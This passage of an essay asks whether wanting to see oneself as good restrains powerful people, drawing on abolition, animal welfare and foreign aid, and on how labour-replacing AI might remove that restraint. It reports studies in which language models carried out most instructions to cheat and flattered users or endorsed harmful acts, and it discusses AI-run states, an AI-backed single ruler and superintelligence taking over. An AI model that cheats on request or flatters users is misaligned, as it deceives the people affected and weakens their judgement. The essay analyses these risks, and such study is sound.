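Kaufmann and Pape explain the Saints' success as a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, politicians trade votes on each other's projects. The Saints had nothing to trade, because they agreed with each other about slavery and little else. Other politicians supported them because it was useful to be on their side. In 1807 the aristocrats who ran Britain were resisting demands to extend the vote, and giving way on slavery, a popular cause, let them seem responsive without threatening their own power at home.

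After 1832 the Saints' allies could offer votes as well as respectability. A reform of Parliament that year gave many middle-class men the vote, and Dissenters now made up about 21 per cent of the electorate. In 1833 nearly 1.5 million people, almost twice the number of voters, signed petitions for emancipation. Elections were close for decades afterwards, so neither party could risk offending the Dissenters. In 1841 the government fell after 33 of its own members deserted it over an attempt to cut the duties that kept slave-grown sugar out of Britain.

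Some politicians needed less persuading. Gwee and Tan studied the votes on withdrawing the squadron and found that members kept it mainly because of their moral principles. Lord Palmerston, who ran British foreign policy for much of the period, called the suppression of the slave trade the proudest achievement of his life. McGregor, in a thesis on Palmerston, finds that public opinion influenced him less than his sense of duty, his humanitarian feelings and his view of British interests. So moral self-image probably affected some of the most powerful people in Britain, but voters made it much easier for them to act on it and might have punished them if they had not.

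Enslaved people also put pressure on Britain to end slavery by rebelling in Barbados in 1816, Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831. Gelien Matthews, a historian at the University of the West Indies, argues that Parliament freed the slaves partly because it feared an endless war, which abolitionists warned it about. Slaves in the colonies could make their owners feel their resentment, unlike Hume's powerless creatures. Rebellion explains emancipation much better than it explains the squadron, because captives on a ship bound for Brazil couldn't frighten anyone in London.

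The £20 million Parliament paid in compensation equalled about 40 per cent of the government's spending in 1833, according to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan*. All of it went to slave owners and none to the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to go on working for the same owners as unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. Anson and Bennett (2022), in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43*, describe the money as part of the compromise that got abolition through Parliament. Most abolitionists had opposed it because they denied that anyone could own a person. But William Wilberforce, the Saints' leader, who was dying when he heard the news, thanked God that England was willing to pay so much.

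By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, merchants, shipowners, manufacturers and their employees bore most of the cost, because they lost business. Taxpayers and shoppers paid the rest. Averaged over the whole country, the loss came to £1.80 a year for someone who earned £100. MacLeod of MacLeod lost far more by feeding his tenants on Skye. The extra duty that kept out slave-grown sugar cost shoppers more than £5 million a year, or about as much every four years as the slave owners had received in total. Shoppers eventually objected, and in 1846, after a popular campaign for free trade, Parliament began to phase out the duty. Britons bought more sugar from Brazil and Cuba, planters there bought more slaves, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping over 78,000 people a year from West Africa.

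Britain did make large sacrifices for people who could give it nothing in return. But the wish to be good mattered most among a large section of the public, whose votes the government needed. Palmerston shared their feelings, and a ruler who needs no votes might too, but nobody could remove her if she lost interest.

### Pets and farm animals

Brown thinks the best modern comparison to slavery is eating meat. In his view, most people know that it is cruel and that they could eat something else, but they carry on because everyone does and because the meat shows no sign of how the animal lived. Many people would reject the comparison, but animals are still a useful test of moral self-image because they cannot petition or rebel, and so have never had any bargaining power.

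Some animals live very well. Americans spent about $152 billion on pets in 2024. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, some people refused to leave without their dogs and cats, and the next year Congress required emergency planners to include pets in their plans. But pets give something back, since people enjoy their company, and a pet's comfort depends on one household's affection. About 5.8 million dogs and cats entered American shelters in 2024, and the shelters killed roughly 600,000 of them.

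People raise and kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Bryant and Hancox (2022), in *Licence to Kill?*, cite an estimate that over 90 per cent of farmed animals live on factory farms, where they are often in pain and cannot behave naturally. Pigs seem to be about as intelligent as dogs, but the law protects them far less. Many American states exempt common farming practices from their cruelty laws, and the federal law on humane slaughter doesn't cover chickens. Farmers have long kept pregnant sows for months in crates too narrow to turn round in, although an owner who kept a dog that way could be prosecuted.

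### How people change their minds about a cow

Most people who eat meat say they dislike cruelty to animals. Psychologists call this the meat paradox. A person could resolve it by giving up meat or by deciding that the animal doesn't suffer much.

In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010), Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian gave some people dried beef to eat and others dried nuts, then asked them all how much concern people owe to animals and what a cow can think and feel. Those who had just eaten beef felt less obligation to animals in general and thought the cow mattered less.

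Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, found that people credit animals with less of a mind if they consider them suitable to eat. This could mean that people prefer to eat simpler animals, so the researchers showed meat eaters a farm animal and described it either as grazing in a field or as on its way to slaughter. People thought the animal had less of a mind when they knew it would become meat. In a third experiment, people rated an animal's mind, learned they were about to eat either beef or an apple, and rated it again. Those expecting beef lowered their ratings, and doing so seemed to make them more comfortable.

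These results have held up better than many other findings about self-image. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (2024) repeated the first two experiments with much larger samples and supported the original conclusions. It did not repeat the third, which is the most direct evidence that people change their minds to feel better.

The dictators who didn't press a button avoided learning about the harm they might do. The meat eaters knew about the harm but decided that it mattered less, and no animal could correct them. Slaveholders had similarly convinced themselves that the people they owned were content.

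Bryant and Hancox tested whether people also use small good deeds as an excuse not to do more, which is known as moral licensing. They asked some British meat eaters to sign a petition for a weekly meat-free day in public canteens, then asked all the participants to pledge to go a week without meat. Those who signed were no less likely to pledge than a group who never saw the petition, so there was no sign of moral licensing. But people who sign such petitions are probably keener than average on eating less meat, which could hide some licensing. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone kept the pledge.

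### What people have paid for hens

Even so, people have accepted some costs for farm animals. The European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens in 2012, though it still allows larger ones. California's voters passed laws in 2008 and 2018 that required more space for hens, pigs and calves, with about 63 per cent in favour each time. The agricultural economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk estimated that egg prices in California rose by about a third when new rules took effect in 2015, and were still 9 per cent higher the following year than they would otherwise have been. For someone who buys 23 dozen eggs a year at $3 a dozen, a 9 per cent increase adds about $6 a year.

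In 2008 fewer than one in ten eggs that Californians bought came from cage-free hens, so many of those who voted for the first law had not been paying extra for such eggs themselves. Some may not have thought about cages while shopping, and others may have been willing to pay only if everyone else had to. It is also easier to vote for such a law than to pay extra for eggs by choice, because voters can feel kind at once, while their own vote almost never decides whether they will have to pay more.

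Animal welfare groups have also persuaded hundreds of food companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens, often by threatening them with embarrassing publicity. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of these groups, reported in 2024 that companies worldwide had kept 89 per cent of the pledges due by the end of 2023. McDonald's finished its American switch nearly two years early, but American companies overall have done worse. By late 2025 a little over 40 per cent of American laying hens were cage-free, up from about 10 per cent a decade earlier. The Department of Agriculture had calculated that companies would need roughly 70 per cent to be cage-free to keep all their promises.

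Companies have been much less willing to improve the lives of chickens raised for meat. Hundreds have promised to buy slower-growing breeds and give the birds more room. According to a study for the European poultry industry, these changes would raise production costs by 37.5 per cent per kilogram of meat. KFC promised to make them in Britain by 2026, but said in 2024 that it could not. Industry figures may be too high, but nobody disputes that this reform costs much more than getting rid of cages.

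### Foreign aid as a test

The slave trade and the hens suggest that people will pay to help the powerless when most people's share is small, the harm is hard to ignore, and an organised group is pressing for it. Abolitionists printed a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with its captives packed side by side, and animal groups publish videos from inside farms. Several American states responded to the videos by making secret filming on farms a crime, although courts have struck down some of those laws. Support weakened when the cost became obvious in shop prices, as it did with sugar in 1846.

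Foreign aid is a fair test of this pattern, because the people it helps live far away and cannot vote in the countries that pay for it. Aid costs donors little, but few of them see the results, and it has fewer committed defenders than abolition had. We should expect rich countries to give a little aid and to cut it easily when they want the money for something else.

Rich countries have long given little aid. Kaufmann and Pape calculate that it averaged 0.33 per cent of donors' national income between 1975 and 1996. About a third of that was tied aid, which recipients had to spend on the donor's goods. In 2024 aid was again about 0.33 per cent of national income, although the donors had become much richer.

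Rich countries then cut their aid. In January 2025 President Trump froze most American foreign aid. By March his administration had cancelled 83 per cent of the programmes at USAID, the country's main aid agency, and in July it closed the agency. Britain announced that it would reduce its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. The saving, 0.2 per cent of national income, is about a ninth of the share that Kaufmann and Pape estimate Britain once gave up to fight slavery. Germany and France also cut their aid. Aid from members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, fell by nearly a quarter in 2025, according to preliminary figures it published in 2026. Researchers writing in *The Lancet* estimated that the American cuts alone could lead to 14 million extra deaths by 2030. Such forecasts are uncertain, but even a small fraction of that number would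 be a terrible loss for a small saving.

The low cost of foreign aid clearly didn't protect it. One reason may be that voters don't know how low the cost is. On average, Americans guess that aid takes up about a quarter of the federal budget, when it takes up about 1 per cent. Many may think they are already making a large sacrifice.

Programmes with organised supporters did somewhat better. President George W. Bush started PEPFAR, America's programme against HIV, in 2003 with strong support from evangelical Christians, and it has saved an estimated 25 million lives. The 2025 freeze disrupted its clinics, but that July senators removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR from Trump's proposed package of savings. For 2026 Congress approved about $50 billion for diplomacy and aid, 16 per cent less than the year before but far more than Trump had requested.

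Norway fits the pattern less well. It gave an average of 1 per cent of its national income in foreign aid between 1975 and 1996, and still gives about that much. Oil has made it very rich, and it has active churches and aid charities, but other countries with similar advantages give far less. Norwegians seem to see generosity abroad as part of their national identity, and governments of both left and right have kept funding it.

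## What would AI change in the way powerful people judge themselves?

The people discussed so far, from Highland landlords to Norwegian voters, all formed their opinions of themselves among other people. A ruler also does this as she gives orders to officers who may balk, takes advice from people who may disagree, and notices whether those around her admire her. AI that replaces labour could do the work of all these people, and nobody has yet seen how well a ruler's conscience would work without them.

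### Soldiers and clerks who can refuse

In May 1989 China's leaders ordered Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, to bring about 15,000 troops into Beijing, where students had occupied Tiananmen Square. Xu objected that the protests were a political problem and refused to lead his men in. He later said he would rather lose his head than be a criminal in the eyes of history. A court martial sentenced him to five years in prison. Other officers led the troops, and on the night of 3 June soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

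The leaders replaced Xu easily, but they had still heard an officer they had promoted, who stood to lose everything, tell them the order was wrong. When enough soldiers refuse, a ruler can fall. In Petrograd in 1917, men of the Volynsky regiment shot demonstrators one day, refused to do it again the next, and brought much of the garrison over to their side. The tsar abdicated that week. Robot soldiers would remove this danger, and they would also spare a ruler from hearing someone she respects tell her no.

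Clerks matter because they can notice abuses in the course of their work. Edmund Morel found out about the abuses in the Congo because he worked for a company that shipped its rubber, and he wondered why the ships went back full of guns. If the shipping office had been automated, nobody would have been there to ask. Machines may keep better records than clerks do, but the ruler would decide who could read them.

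Subordinates can also make a leader uncomfortable by looking appalled. In August 1941 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, watched his men shoot about a hundred people near Minsk. One of his generals, Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, claimed after the war that he had told Himmler to look at the shooters' eyes, because these men were finished for life. Himmler had his staff look for methods that would be easier on the killers, and before the end of the year they were using gas vans. In a 1943 speech he praised SS officers for having stood among heaps of corpses and remained decent. He cared about the men's distress, and perhaps about his own, but he dealt with it by changing the method of killing instead of ending the killing.

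Most people who receive terrible orders obey them. When a German police battalion of about 500 men was ordered to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in Poland, in 1942, its commander offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen accepted at once. A ruler who replaced her soldiers with machines would no longer face the risk that they might refuse. That risk has often failed to restrain rulers, but it was sometimes the only restraint left.

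### Asking a machine to do it

Powerful people have long used subordinates to keep their distance from the harm they cause. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, people believed they were giving a man electric shocks. When he was in another room, 65 per cent went on to the highest voltage, but only 30 per cent did so when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate. In a version where somebody else pressed the switch and the participant only helped with the test, 37 of 40 stayed to the end.

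*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Each participant watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35 for everyone, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some of the 597 participants reported the numbers themselves. The rest instructed a simple program to report for them, in one of three ways.

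| Who reported the rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A program following the participant's rule for each number | About 75% |
| A program trained on example data that the participant chose | About 50% |
| A program whose goal the participant set on a dial, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same.

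A participant who turns a dial towards profit gets much the same money as one who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6", but she doesn't have to put the lie into words, so she can more easily go on thinking of herself as honest. The dial may exaggerate the effect, because six of its seven settings counted as cheating, and a person who set it at random would usually have looked dishonest. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues looked at how far the reported numbers exceeded the real ones.

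Rulers mostly give vague orders. A ruler who tells her AI systems to cut spending in the northern towns by a fifth never has to choose which clinic closes. She could have given a minister the same order, but the minister might have come back to ask whether she really meant to close the children's ward.

Köbis and colleagues next measured that difference by having 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. They recruited 975 others to act as the human agents. People asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans to. In a later version about declaring income for tax, they asked machines to cheat only slightly more. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and humans 85.0 per cent.

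The agents' behaviour differed much more. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models carried out roughly 60 to 95 per cent. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well out of date, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. Forbidding the models to cheat reduced the cheating, most of all when the researchers added an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's own message, which a user who wanted to cheat would not do.

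Developers could train an AI to refuse terrible orders more reliably than soldiers do. The ruler's two million subjects would then be safer than the students in Beijing were, as long as she couldn't retrain the AI or switch to another. China's leaders could imprison Xu, but they couldn't change his conscience and send him back to his troops.

People also use human agents to avoid feeling selfish. In Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber's version of the dictator game, participants who could choose an agent to divide the money tended to pick the ones who gave least. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes that experiment but reports that delegating to artificial agents encouraged cooperation in a different game, where a group had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. But those players would have suffered from the disaster themselves,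 whereas a ruler can order cuts that affect only other people.

Delegating decisions to AI doesn't seem to attract much blame either. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants treated people who had chosen to let a language model decide for them about as well as people who had been randomly assigned to have the model decide. A ruler who lets AI decide who gets medical care might therefore hear few complaints about the delegation itself.

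### Advisers who take her side

A ruler who has harmed someone may still learn about it from an adviser. Current AI systems are poor at pointing out such harm because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them excessively. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that their answers endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people's answers did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models' answers supported the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

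The researchers then ran three experiments to measure how this affects people. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Half talked to a version that endorsed their behaviour and half to one that disapproved of it. After eight exchanges, those who had talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. In these letters, 75 per cent of those who had talked to the disapproving version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had talked to the endorsing one.

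The experiment had no neutral version, so it can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. If it came mostly from criticism, a few minutes with a frank AI can make people readier to admit that they behaved badly. But participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering AI more and were 13 per cent more willing to go back to it. Many described it as objective or honest. Its replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which for a ruler would usually be the point of view of the people she governs.

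### Would a truthful AI make self-deception harder?

In the 2026 debate about who should control superhuman AI, the more optimistic participant expected this problem to disappear. Human advisers flatter rulers because they want something or are afraid. In 1959, for example, a Soviet party boss, Alexei Larionov, promised to triple his region's meat deliveries in a year, and Nikita Khrushchev praised him. Larionov kept the promise by having farms slaughter their dairy cows and breeding animals, and production collapsed the next year. The optimist argued that a machine has no career to protect, and that an AI clever enough to invent new technologies must be very good at telling truth from fantasy, so it would hardly flatter anyone by accident. The ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember asking, whereas ordinary self-deception works because people don't notice themselves doing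 it.

The point about remembering is the best part of this argument. It fits the idea that people judge their characters by their past actions, since someone who remembers ordering her adviser to stop telling her the truth has strong evidence that she isn't good. The point about cleverness is weaker, because an AI can know the truth and still say something else, and a very capable one would be better at working out what she wants to hear.

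The other participant replied that rulers have always wanted yes-men and would never accept an AI that second-guessed them. As evidence, the participant said the American government had just demanded that Anthropic's AI not restrict what the government did. That demand concerned limits on how the government could use the AI, so it is better evidence that rulers dislike AI that refuses them than that they dislike AI that criticises them. But the experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the general point, because participants preferred the flattering AI and thought it was being fair. They would have had no reason to feel guilty about preferring it. A ruler could likewise get flattery without ordering it, by asking for a more constructive tone or by trying three advisers and keeping the one that seemed wisest. The optimist admitted that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions,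 and that this might lead a ruler to ask for flattery after all.

An honest AI adviser would therefore be most useful to a ruler who already wants to know the truth. Within seconds, it could summarize the inspector's report on her hospital and tell her what had happened to the patients. A ruler who would not have read the report could get an equally fluent explanation of why the deaths were not her fault.

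### Do newer models flatter less?

Newer AI models don't seem, on average, to be less sycophantic than older ones. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rated models released over several years, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave users more reasons for what they were inclined to do than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes how Stanford researchers repeated tests of 50 known quirks on 20 models. Almost half the quirks had practically vanished in newer models, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown stronger.

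AI companies can reduce their models' flattery when they try. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 flattered users less than ChatGPT-4o did and was less likely to reinforce their delusions. It also found that one model's behaviour completely reversed between two tests two months apart. An AI that advises a ruler might change as suddenly after an update.

It is hard to say which models are most honest, because results depend on the test. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) rated Gemini 3.1 Pro among the most flattering of ten models, and rated flattery by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 as relatively low or moderate. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) found that in consumer apps a related model, Gemini 3 Flash, flattered least of the four they tested, and that three of the four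 flattered more in those apps than through the developer interface. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 81.6 per cent in the app and 63.6 per cent through the developer interface.

In one test, Klem and Peters described each of 1,000 quarrels to the models twice, once from each side. A model that told both people they had done nothing wrong was siding with whoever was speaking. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this in 82.3 per cent of cases through the developers' interface and 43.0 per cent in the app. A ruler who consulted a private AI adviser about a land dispute would be close to this situation, because the adviser would hear her version and perhaps never the farmers'. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports a similar bias in seven models, which judged the same behaviour more leniently when they were talking to the person responsible.

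Models do object on ethical grounds, but not reliably. Cheng and colleagues gave their 11 models statements describing harmful acts, such as lying about when a document was sent or copying a supervisor's signature onto some work. On average, the models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of the replies that clearly took a side. Some of those models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so current ones may object more often. An AI adviser would also get to know a ruler over the years. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* warns that models can start to mirror a user's views over long conversations, although its researchers think developers can prevent this.

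*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them were often sycophantic by default, and all became less so when a standing instruction told them to put accuracy first. The same instruction made most of them colder with users who deserved sympathy. So whoever writes the instructions can already choose between a franker adviser and a more flattering one, and a ruler would make that choice for their own adviser.

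### Whose admiration would she want?

Machines can grow a ruler's food and guard her palace, but she may still want people to think well of her. That wish could protect her subjects after she stops depending on them materially, provided she wants their good opinion in particular.

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel gave a reason why she might. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), he imagined two people who fight for each other's recognition until one gives in and becomes the other's servant. The master now has the servant's recognition, but it cannot satisfy him because he doesn't regard the servant as an equal.

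If Hegel is right, a ruler who wanted admiration worth having would need some people free enough to withhold it, but she wouldn't need millions of them. If there are other rulers, their admiration may be enough. It would be the hardest to fake, because they have their own AI systems and no reason to fear her, but they may not care how she treats her subjects. The wealthy New York donors Francie Ostrower interviewed cared much more about one another's opinions than about those of the people they helped.

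A ruler learns little from the public's approval if people are afraid of her. According to the Roman historian Suetonius, the emperor Nero had more than 5,000 young men trained in different styles of applause for his singing, and let nobody leave the theatre while he performed. Suetonius was hostile to Nero and may have exaggerated. But Nero clearly wanted an audience, and this didn't make him treat Romans well, because he could get applause without doing so.

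It is harder for a ruler to control how posterity will judge her. Xu was thinking of posterity when he refused his orders, and a ruler who worries about it today has to assume that later historians will read her papers. Leopold II burned most of the Congo's records to avoid this. A ruler whose machines kept all the records and taught all the children could go further and decide what later generations learned about her. She might also hope to be remembered for a space programme rather than for the towns she had neglected.

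AI companions would be the easiest audience to please. In 1997 the psychologists B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had a computer praise people's work, and told some of them beforehand that the praise would have nothing to do with how well they did. Those told this felt about as good as people who believed the praise was sincere. This small experiment suggests that admiration can be pleasant even to someone who knows it means nothing. When Cheng and colleagues showed participants identical replies, those who thought a person had written them trusted the replies more than those who thought an AI had. But flattery made both groups equally sure that they were in the right.

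The wish for admiration restrains a ruler only if she would lose admiration by behaving badly. Suppose that closing the town's hospital would save her $5 million a year, and that she would pay $20 million a year to be sure of being admired. If she thinks her subjects are 90 per cent likely to admire her with the hospital open and 30 per cent likely with it closed, keeping it open is worth 0.6 × $20 million, or $12 million, to her, so she keeps it open. Now suppose that her AI companions admire her whatever she does, and that this satisfies three-quarters of her wish. Her subjects' admiration is then worth only $5 million to her, and keeping the hospital open is worth 0.6 × $5 million, or $3 million. This is less than she would save by closing it, so she closes it even though she still cares what her subjects think.

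A ruler could avoid this by building AI companions that praised her only when she deserved it. Adam Smith's "man within" is supposed to judge her in the same way, and a machine with all the facts might do it better. But she would have to want such a companion and then tolerate it, even though she could replace it at any moment with one that praised her whatever she did.

| Support for moral self-image | What labour-replacing AI does to it | How good the evidence is |
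|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and staff who can refuse | Removes it, unless the machines refuse and she can't retrain them | Fairly good. History shows that refusals matter, and older AI models obeyed far more often than people did |
| Clerks who can leak | Removes the clerks, but may leave better records | Weak. It rests on reasoning from past cases |
| Closeness to the harm | Weakens it, especially when she gives machines vague goals | Good for small-scale cheating, untested for serious harm |
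| Advisers who disagree | Strengthens it if she wants the truth, weakens it if she doesn't | Good that current AI flatters and that people like it. None on rulers or superhuman AI |
| Approval of other powerful people | Leaves it in place while she has peers | Moderate, and mostly from wealthy donors |
| Approval of the public | Weakens it, because she no longer needs the public and can get praise elsewhere | Weak. Small experiments on flattery and a few historical cases |
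| Judgement of posterity | Weakens it if she controls records and schools | Speculative |

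## If generosity became almost free, would it be enough?

The ruler who cared only a little about her subjects' admiration closed the hospital to save $5 million a year. If AI raised her income to $5 trillion a year, the hospital would cost one millionth of it, the equivalent of five cents for someone who earns $50,000. At that price, even a faint wish to think well of herself might keep the hospital open. Engel and Van Lange's finding that most people do small kindnesses when doing so means giving up almost nothing offers some support for this hope.

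### How small a share would do?

The optimistic argument runs as follows.

1. AI will make the world many times richer than it is now.
2. A few people will own most of the new wealth, and some of them will care at least a little about everyone else, or about being the kind of person who does.
3. In such a rich world, a tiny share of the wealth would keep everyone comfortable.
4. People who care a little will give up a tiny share.
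5. Everyone will therefore be comfortable, even if nobody needs them.

The argument fails at today's level of wealth. In October 2026 the Anthropic founders' pledge was worth about $79 billion, or $9.63 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. American billionaires owned roughly $6 trillion at the end of 2024, and 1 per cent of that is about $7.60 for each person outside the United States. But if their wealth doubled 16 times, it would be 65,536 times larger, and the same 1 per cent would give each of those people about $500,000. Sixteen doublings would take about 375 years at 3 per cent growth a year, or 16 years if AI doubled the economy every year.

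People need an income as well as a one-time gift. Paying everyone alive $10,000 a year would cost $82 trillion a year, about two-thirds of what the world now produces annually.

| World output compared with today | Share needed to pay everyone $10,000 a year |
|---|---|
| The same | 68% |
| 10 times larger | 6.8% |
| 200 times larger | 0.34% |
| 1,000 times larger | 0.07% |
| 65,536 times larger (16 doublings) | 0.001% |

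If the owners of AI gave 0.33 per cent of their income, the share that rich countries gave in aid in 2024, the world economy would have to grow about 200-fold before everyone received $10,000 a year. If they gave only a millionth, everyone would receive about $960 a year after the economy had doubled 16 times, which is below the international extreme-poverty line of $3 a day.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, imagines far more wealth than this. He writes for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear ending up in a "permanent underclass". Alexander thinks AI is much likelier to bring either extinction or plenty for all than rule by oligarchs, and that his readers would be fine even under oligarchs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged 10 per cent of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander reasons that at worst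 they would each own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. The example is partly a joke, but a tenth of a galaxy with 400 billion stars would be 40 billion stars, or nearly five for everyone alive. However, Amodei would have to become one of the owners and then keep a promise he made before he had that much wealth.

### Would safety make a ruler kinder?

The optimist in the 2026 debate about superhuman AI thinks that absolute power would probably improve the person who held it. Neither participant wants one person in charge, but they disagree about how bad that would be. Both would prefer that nobody build such AI, or that it follow human morality instead of one person's orders.

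In the optimist's view, most people wish others more good than harm, and past rulers did terrible things mainly because they were greedy, misinformed or afraid. A king who lost his throne might be killed, and his children with him. A loyal AI would keep the ruler safe, tell her the truth and give her more than she could ever use. She would then have decades or centuries to reconsider her views, and the optimist expects that most people would rather spend that time as a hero than as a villain if both were equally easy. The optimist puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent and of a very bad one at 1 to 10 per cent, mostly because a sadist or psychopath might take power, but admits that these figures are guesses.

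One of the optimist's historical examples is Russia in the last decades of serfdom. The optimist says that nobles exploited their serfs for money but were rarely cruel for pleasure, and that some of the worst abuses came from nobles facing financial ruin. The optimist admits to knowing about this period only from asking AI models, so the example adds little. The Irish famine is better evidence for the same idea, since many landlords were close to insolvency when they evicted people.

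The pessimist replies that history limits how good we may assume people to be. If people were good enough by nature, rich countries would not have so much easily preventable homelessness. The pessimist also points out that Leopold II treated Belgians well while his agents terrorised the Congolese, and attributes the difference to his much greater power over the Congolese.

Leopold wanted rubber, so he doesn't show how someone who already had everything would behave. The Countess of Sutherland is a better test. She was rich and secure, yet her managers cleared thousands of tenants in the name of improvement. The student leaders who could set their own pay were also safe, and they took more as their power grew. Removing fear may help, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

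The optimist also relies heavily on time, but a ruler who lets a province starve cannot bring its people back if she later regrets it, and she could stop being kind at any moment, even after a century. She may also have little reason to reflect. People often rethink their lives because something has gone wrong, and an AI that can solve all her problems can also keep her entertained. Even the optimist's own estimate of the risk, 5 per cent, is frightening when nobody could vote the ruler out.

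### Why a low price isn't enough

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes a similar argument about machines, that superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. He calculates that Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury-goods company LVMH, is $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. He would if he wanted to, but that would depend very little on the size of his fortune.

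Yudkowsky was writing about machines that might not care about people at all. Human owners are a more hopeful case, because nearly all of them care about somebody. Humanity spends far more than a millionth of its resources on creatures that have no power over it, and people seldom hurt such creatures for no reason. Arnault has given away much more than $77. His family and company promised €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire, and in 2023 the family gave €10 million to a French food charity. But he chose both causes, and the cathedral was promised twenty times as much as the food charity received.

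A small concern also gives way to any stronger one, however rich a person is. Someone may be fond of the wild flowers in a meadow and still pave it over because she wants a car park slightly more. AI could make food and medicine almost free, but it can't make more of the Earth's surface. Suppose owners always spend 2 per cent of their income on land. If their incomes rise a thousandfold and the amount of land stays the same, the price of land also rises a thousandfold, so giving up the land under a town takes the same share of their income as before. A ruler might gladly feed her two million subjects for ever and still want the coastal land they live on, much as settlers in California and Tasmania wanted land that other people were living on.

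### Other people to be good to

In an earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), Alexander suggests that owners who settle other planets might compete for subjects by offering them better lives. That would help people only if the owners wanted subjects and could not stop them from leaving. When Highland landlords needed kelp workers, they tried to stop them from leaving.

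Alexander also considers owners who fill their planets with their own descendants, or with people designed to order. He expects the owners to treat these people well. But everyone left on Earth might then be a tiny fraction of humanity. An owner could neglect them while being kind to billions of others, and might not think less of herself for it. McMorris of South Carolina did something similar on a smaller scale when he sold an old woman for his daughter's benefit.

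Owners who do care about existing people may still want to change them. The pessimist in the debate imagines a ruler who imposes a religion, tries to "cure" gay people or sets out to create a new kind of citizen. A person who could give a weaker species what it wants for $5 might prefer to spend the $5 on teaching it to want something better. Wealth increases this danger, because a ruler with enough AI could put a teacher in every home, while colonial governments could not afford an official in every village.

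### Generosity among rivals

An owner's goodwill matters only while she still owns something. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026) argues that billionaires won't keep their AI companies for long. In a serious war, the state would want their factories, and they have no army to resist with. Governments that seize property today usually suffer economically later, because people stop investing and working hard, but AI systems would work just as well for a new owner. Pledges like those of Anthropic's founders would then be worthless, because generals and politicians would hold the shares. In the essay's account, states that let AI make their decisions would beat slower ones that waited for humans, until no human was in charge anywhere.

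The essay's weakest point is its claim that the rich have too little political power to prevent this. They may already have enough influence over the state to do so, or one person may control both the state and the companies. But the essay is right that an owner's rights depend on whoever has the weapons.

Generosity can also weaken a ruler against her rivals, though how much depends on the size of the gift. Suppose two countries would each double their economies every year if their rulers reinvested everything. If one ruler gives away 1 per cent of each year's growth, her economy will be about 5 per cent smaller than her rival's after ten years. If she gives away 30 per cent, it will be about 80 per cent smaller. She could probably accept the smaller loss, unless she believed that even a slight lead would decide a war.

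The pressure would therefore be greatest at the beginning, when keeping everyone comfortable still took a large share of output. People would have to live through those years before generosity became almost free. The optimist expects the contest between rivals to be short, because they can't spend everything on weapons indefinitely. The pessimist thinks competition can use up any amount of wealth, so there would never be plenty for everyone. Nobody knows which is right. The optimist's solution is a single ruler, which would remove the rivals but also anyone who could restrain her.

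### Who seizes power, and who inherits it

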